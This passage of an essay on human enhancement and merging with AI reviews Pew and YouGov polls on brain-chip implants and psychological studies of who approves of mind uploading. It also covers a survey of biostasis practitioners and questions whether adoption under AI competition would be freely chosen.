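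Agar would rather we not create beings of higher moral status. In his 2012 article he argues that their needs would take precedence over ours, but that we have no duty to bring those needs into existence. He compares avoiding this outcome to cutting greenhouse gases, which can be right even when the harm is only probable. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* suggests that harm to others may be a stronger basis for opposing enhancement than complaints that it is unnatural or inauthentic. However, a ban on enhancing humans wouldn't stop AI from outcompeting unenhanced people, so on its own it would protect them only from enhanced people.

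Unenhanced voters can insist on any of these protections while they are still the majority and do most of the work. Hanson told MIT IDE that the em revolution could happen within five years of first appearing, and that people should prepare beforehand instead of waiting for clear signs. Many democracies would hold only one national election in that time.

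## What do the public and specialists think of implants, enhancement and uploading?

Polls about brain chips suggest that most people would decline to merge with AI, at least at first. Protecting those who decline would therefore be a larger problem than if most people wanted to merge.

Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants*, published in March 2022, reports that 78 percent of American adults would not want a brain chip that allowed healthy people "to far more quickly and accurately process information" if one were available, while 20 percent would. Pew surveyed 10,260 adults in November 2021. According to its *Computer chips in human brains*, the panel was drawn from home addresses chosen at random, so nearly every adult had a chance of taking part.

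Even fewer people, 13 percent, thought widespread use of the chips would be a good idea for society, while 56 percent thought it a bad idea and 31 percent weren't sure. So at least 7 percent of adults would take a chip without being convinced that its spread was a good thing, which is consistent if they want an edge over others. Six in ten expected that if chips became common, most people would feel pressure to get one. Sixty-two percent thought chips would make people more productive at work, but only 24 percent expected better decisions, and 31 percent expected worse ones.

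### Repairing people and improving them

Most Americans don't object to brain chips in principle. In the 2021 survey, 77 percent favoured chips that would help paralysed people move, and 64 percent favoured using them to treat mental decline in old age. Support fell to 32 percent for turning thoughts into text, and to 25 percent for searching the internet by thought, which 42 percent opposed. Of the four uses, searching by thought is closest to what Musk and Altman have in mind. The text result is harder to interpret because the question gave no medical purpose, and some respondents might have answered differently if they had thought of people who can't speak.

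Treatment could still lead to enhancement. An implant that gave a woman of 75 the memory she had at 40 would count as treatment. It would then be hard to explain why a man of 60 who keeps forgetting names shouldn't have one too.

An earlier survey, described in Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*, covered 4,726 adults and ran from 5 April to 2 May 2016. Pew's *Public opinion on the future use of brain implants* reports that 47 percent thought an implant appropriate if it gave people abilities equal to their own peak. The figure was 39 percent if it made them much better than their peak, and 30 percent if it took them far above any human to date. Keeping up with superhuman AI would require the last kind of implant, which had the least support.

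### Has opinion moved?

The 2016 survey asked about a chip that would give healthy people "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information in everyday life". The table compares the answers with those from 2021.

| | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Would want a chip | 32% | 20% |
| Would not want one | 66% | 78% |
| Chips meddle with nature and cross a line | 51% | 63% |
| Chips are no different from other ways of bettering ourselves | 46% | 35% |
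| People will probably use chips before anyone fully understands the effects | 74% | 78% |

Americans seem to have become warier. The samples are too large for chance to explain a 12-point change, but the wording might explain part of it. Pew Research Center calls the two descriptions "similar though not identical", and the later one no longer promised better concentration, which may be the benefit many people want most. The share of people who had heard at least a little about the idea barely changed, from 38 percent in 2016 to 37 percent in 2021.

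Both surveys came before ChatGPT and before Neuralink's first human implant. In February 2024, just after that implant made the news, the polling company YouGov surveyed between 500 and 2,002 people in each of 17 countries and territories. One in five said they would consider having a chip in their brain if the technology became commercially available. The share was 11 percent in the United States and Britain, 20 percent in Italy and Poland, 35 percent in Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, and 38 percent in India.

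The American figure does not show a further fall from 20 percent, because Pew's respondents knew what the chip would do for them, while YouGov's account of its poll mentions no particular benefit. The high figures from India and Indonesia are also less reliable than they look, because the Indian sample was urban and the Indonesian one represented only people who are online. Still, the gap between India and Britain is large, and a history of merger based only on American polls would probably overstate people's reluctance.

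### With an off switch

In the 2021 survey, 59 percent said that widespread use of brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, 31 percent said this would make no difference, and 9 percent said it would make chips less acceptable. Vanian (2022) wrote in the Fortune article *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains* that six in ten Americans "would consider" having a chip if it had a switch. The survey doesn't support that, because someone could find the chips more acceptable with a switch and still refuse one. The same article reports that 78 percent were against the chips.

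Control seems to matter a great deal. In 2016, 51 percent of respondents said that a permanent and irreversible implant would be less acceptable to them. In 2021, 53 percent said that chips would be more acceptable if they didn't require surgery. When asked who should play a major role in setting standards, 65 percent chose people with the implants and 64 percent chose doctors, compared with 46 percent for manufacturers and 44 percent for federal agencies.

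Scan-and-copy uploading couldn't be switched off, and being able to switch off an implant would do little for someone whose job depended on leaving it on.

### Religion, sex and age

Religion divides Americans on brain chips more than anything else these surveys measured. In 2021, 81 percent of highly religious people said chips for healthy people meddle with nature, while the least religious were evenly split. Sixty-one percent of atheists thought chips were no different from other ways of bettering ourselves. In 2016, 58 percent of atheists said they would want a chip, compared with 19 percent of white evangelical Protestants. Some people who called chips immoral that year said the chips would change God's plan, and a few mentioned the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation.

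But religion doesn't explain the general reluctance. Even among the least religious, only 44 percent said in 2016 that they would want a chip, and no more than a third did in 2021.

Men are more open to brain implants than women are. In the 2021 survey, 20 percent of men and 6 percent of women thought widespread use would be good for society, and in YouGov's poll 25 percent of men and 15 percent of women would consider a chip. After Pew Research Center adjusted for religion, education and sex, the youngest and oldest adults were about equally likely to want an implant. If that is right, opposition won't fade just because younger generations replace older ones.

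### Judging a man who uploads himself

Few people have had reason to form an opinion about mind uploading, so psychologists in Helsinki gave people a story to judge. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) describes four studies with 952 participants in all. In the story, adapted from Moravec's robot surgeon, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer. When they finish, his body goes limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" on a scale from 1 to 7.

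The pilot study surveyed 268 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Religious participants and those who cared a lot about purity (a moral concern with chastity, decency and degradation) condemned the scientist more, while science fiction enthusiasts condemned him less. The effects were modest. With the other factors held constant, each extra point on the seven-point purity scale went with a quarter of a point more condemnation, and each extra point of enthusiasm for science fiction with a tenth of a point less. Together, the three factors explained about a fifth of the variation in condemnation.

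People who enjoy careful reasoning also approved more, but this link disappeared once the researchers took purity into account. They suspect that approval has less to do with being rational than with not being easily disgusted. In their later studies, people who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn the upload.

In the second study, 160 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, each read one of four randomly assigned versions, in which the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no detectable difference to their answers, although with about 40 readers per version the study could have missed a moderate one. Concern for purity and familiarity with science fiction again predicted the answers, but religion no longer did once the analysis included people's moral values.

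Across the four studies, whether the scientist's body died in the process didn't affect approval. People who were anxious about death were more likely to approve, and so, oddly, were people who condemn suicide. Those who condemn suicide would presumably have condemned the scientist too if they had thought he was killing himself. Participants probably believed the story, in which he wakes up, so the experiments can't tell us whether ordinary people think they would survive an upload.

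Older people condemned uploading more than younger people did, according to passages from the paper quoted in the LessWrong post *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*. The researchers attribute this partly to younger people having grown up with films and books in which minds change bodies. Uploading may therefore become more acceptable over time, while Pew's figures suggest that brain chips may not.

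Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, gave the same kind of story to 1,007 native English speakers, and measured their personalities and their willingness to kill one person to save several. They had predicted that people with psychopathic traits would approve of uploading. This was wrong, but people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, did approve more. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that antisocial people might be disproportionately likely to adopt the technology. This would be alarming if the first person to upload could gain as much power as some fear. But the conclusion goes further than the evidence, because participants judged someone else's decision, and the researchers did not ask whether they would upload their own minds.

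*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) is a second analysis of the same people, focused on their beliefs about death. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval of mind uploading was 4.58 among people who thought nothing survives the body, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered approved a little less, but this accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in approval.

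The average rating across all 1,007 participants is about 4.2, slightly on the approving side. That looks much more favorable than the polls on brain chips, but nearly two-thirds of these participants were atheists or agnostics, and about 60 percent had a degree. They were also judging whether a man may do something to himself in a story where it works, and people can accept that without wanting to do it themselves.

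### The people who preserve brains

Some people have thought hard about uploading because it might one day revive them after death. Biostasis means preserving people after legal death, with cold, chemicals or both, in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, run between April and June 2025, of 22 people who work or used to work in the field. One question asked what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done as well as possible. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would be revival and that their experience would continue, and three leaned that way, making 73 percent in total. Four mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival and one leaned that way, making 23 percent, and the remaining person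 was unsure.

These respondents are far from typical. McKenzie and colleagues found them through their own contacts and among the speakers at a biostasis conference, and 24 of the 46 people invited didn't reply. People who doubt that anyone can come back from preservation rarely work in the field, and some who do work in it have money at stake. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge most of this. With only 22 answers, two people changing their minds would have moved the result by nine points. The question also let anyone with no interest in biostasis answer as they imagined a friend who had signed up would, so some answers may be guesses about other people.

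On average, the practitioners gave a 62 percent chance that it will ever be technically possible to revive people preserved in 2025 or earlier through emulation, well above the median neuroscientist's answer to a similar question.

Even in this favourable group, almost a quarter thought that the emulation wouldn't be them. Other groups are more doubtful. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of cryonicists, people who want to be frozen after death, in which about half thought that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite a survey of philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, in which 40 percent called the journey death and 35 percent called it survival. Studying the question more doesn't seem to bring people closer to agreement.

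One practitioner remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic about uploading, while one of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn it was an emulation. If so, the first uploads will all report success, because only enthusiasts will have volunteered.

### Would people choose to merge?

These answers don't reliably predict how many people will have implants or upload themselves. The respondents were imagining a device with no price, no known risks and no existing users to learn from, and in 2016 most of them had never heard of the idea. People might accept implants once their friends had them, as Chalmers expects with uploading. But the surveys could also overstate demand, since agreeing to an implant in a survey is much easier than agreeing to brain surgery.

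Researchers can ask patients more definite questions about implants than they can ask healthy people, because nobody yet knows what an implant could do for someone healthy. *Perception of Brain-Computer Interface Implantation Surgery for Motor, Sensory, and Autonomic Restoration* (2025) describes a survey of people with spinal cord injuries or strokes. The researchers told participants that surgeons would have to implant a grid of electrodes, and asked whether they would consider it in return for particular amounts of movement or feeling.

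The poll questions also didn't mention competition from AI. Someone who turns down a chip today might accept one if refusing meant losing her job and her say in politics to machines, but that would hardly be the free choice that premise 4 of the case for merger requires.

The surveys are more useful as a record of what people wanted before anyone pressured them to adopt these technologies. If seven in ten Americans had implants by 2045, supporters would say that people had seen the benefits and changed their minds, while critics would say that employers had left them no choice. Pollsters could test these explanations by asking people with implants whether they would keep them if nobody else had one. If most said no, the merger would have happened without most people wanting it.
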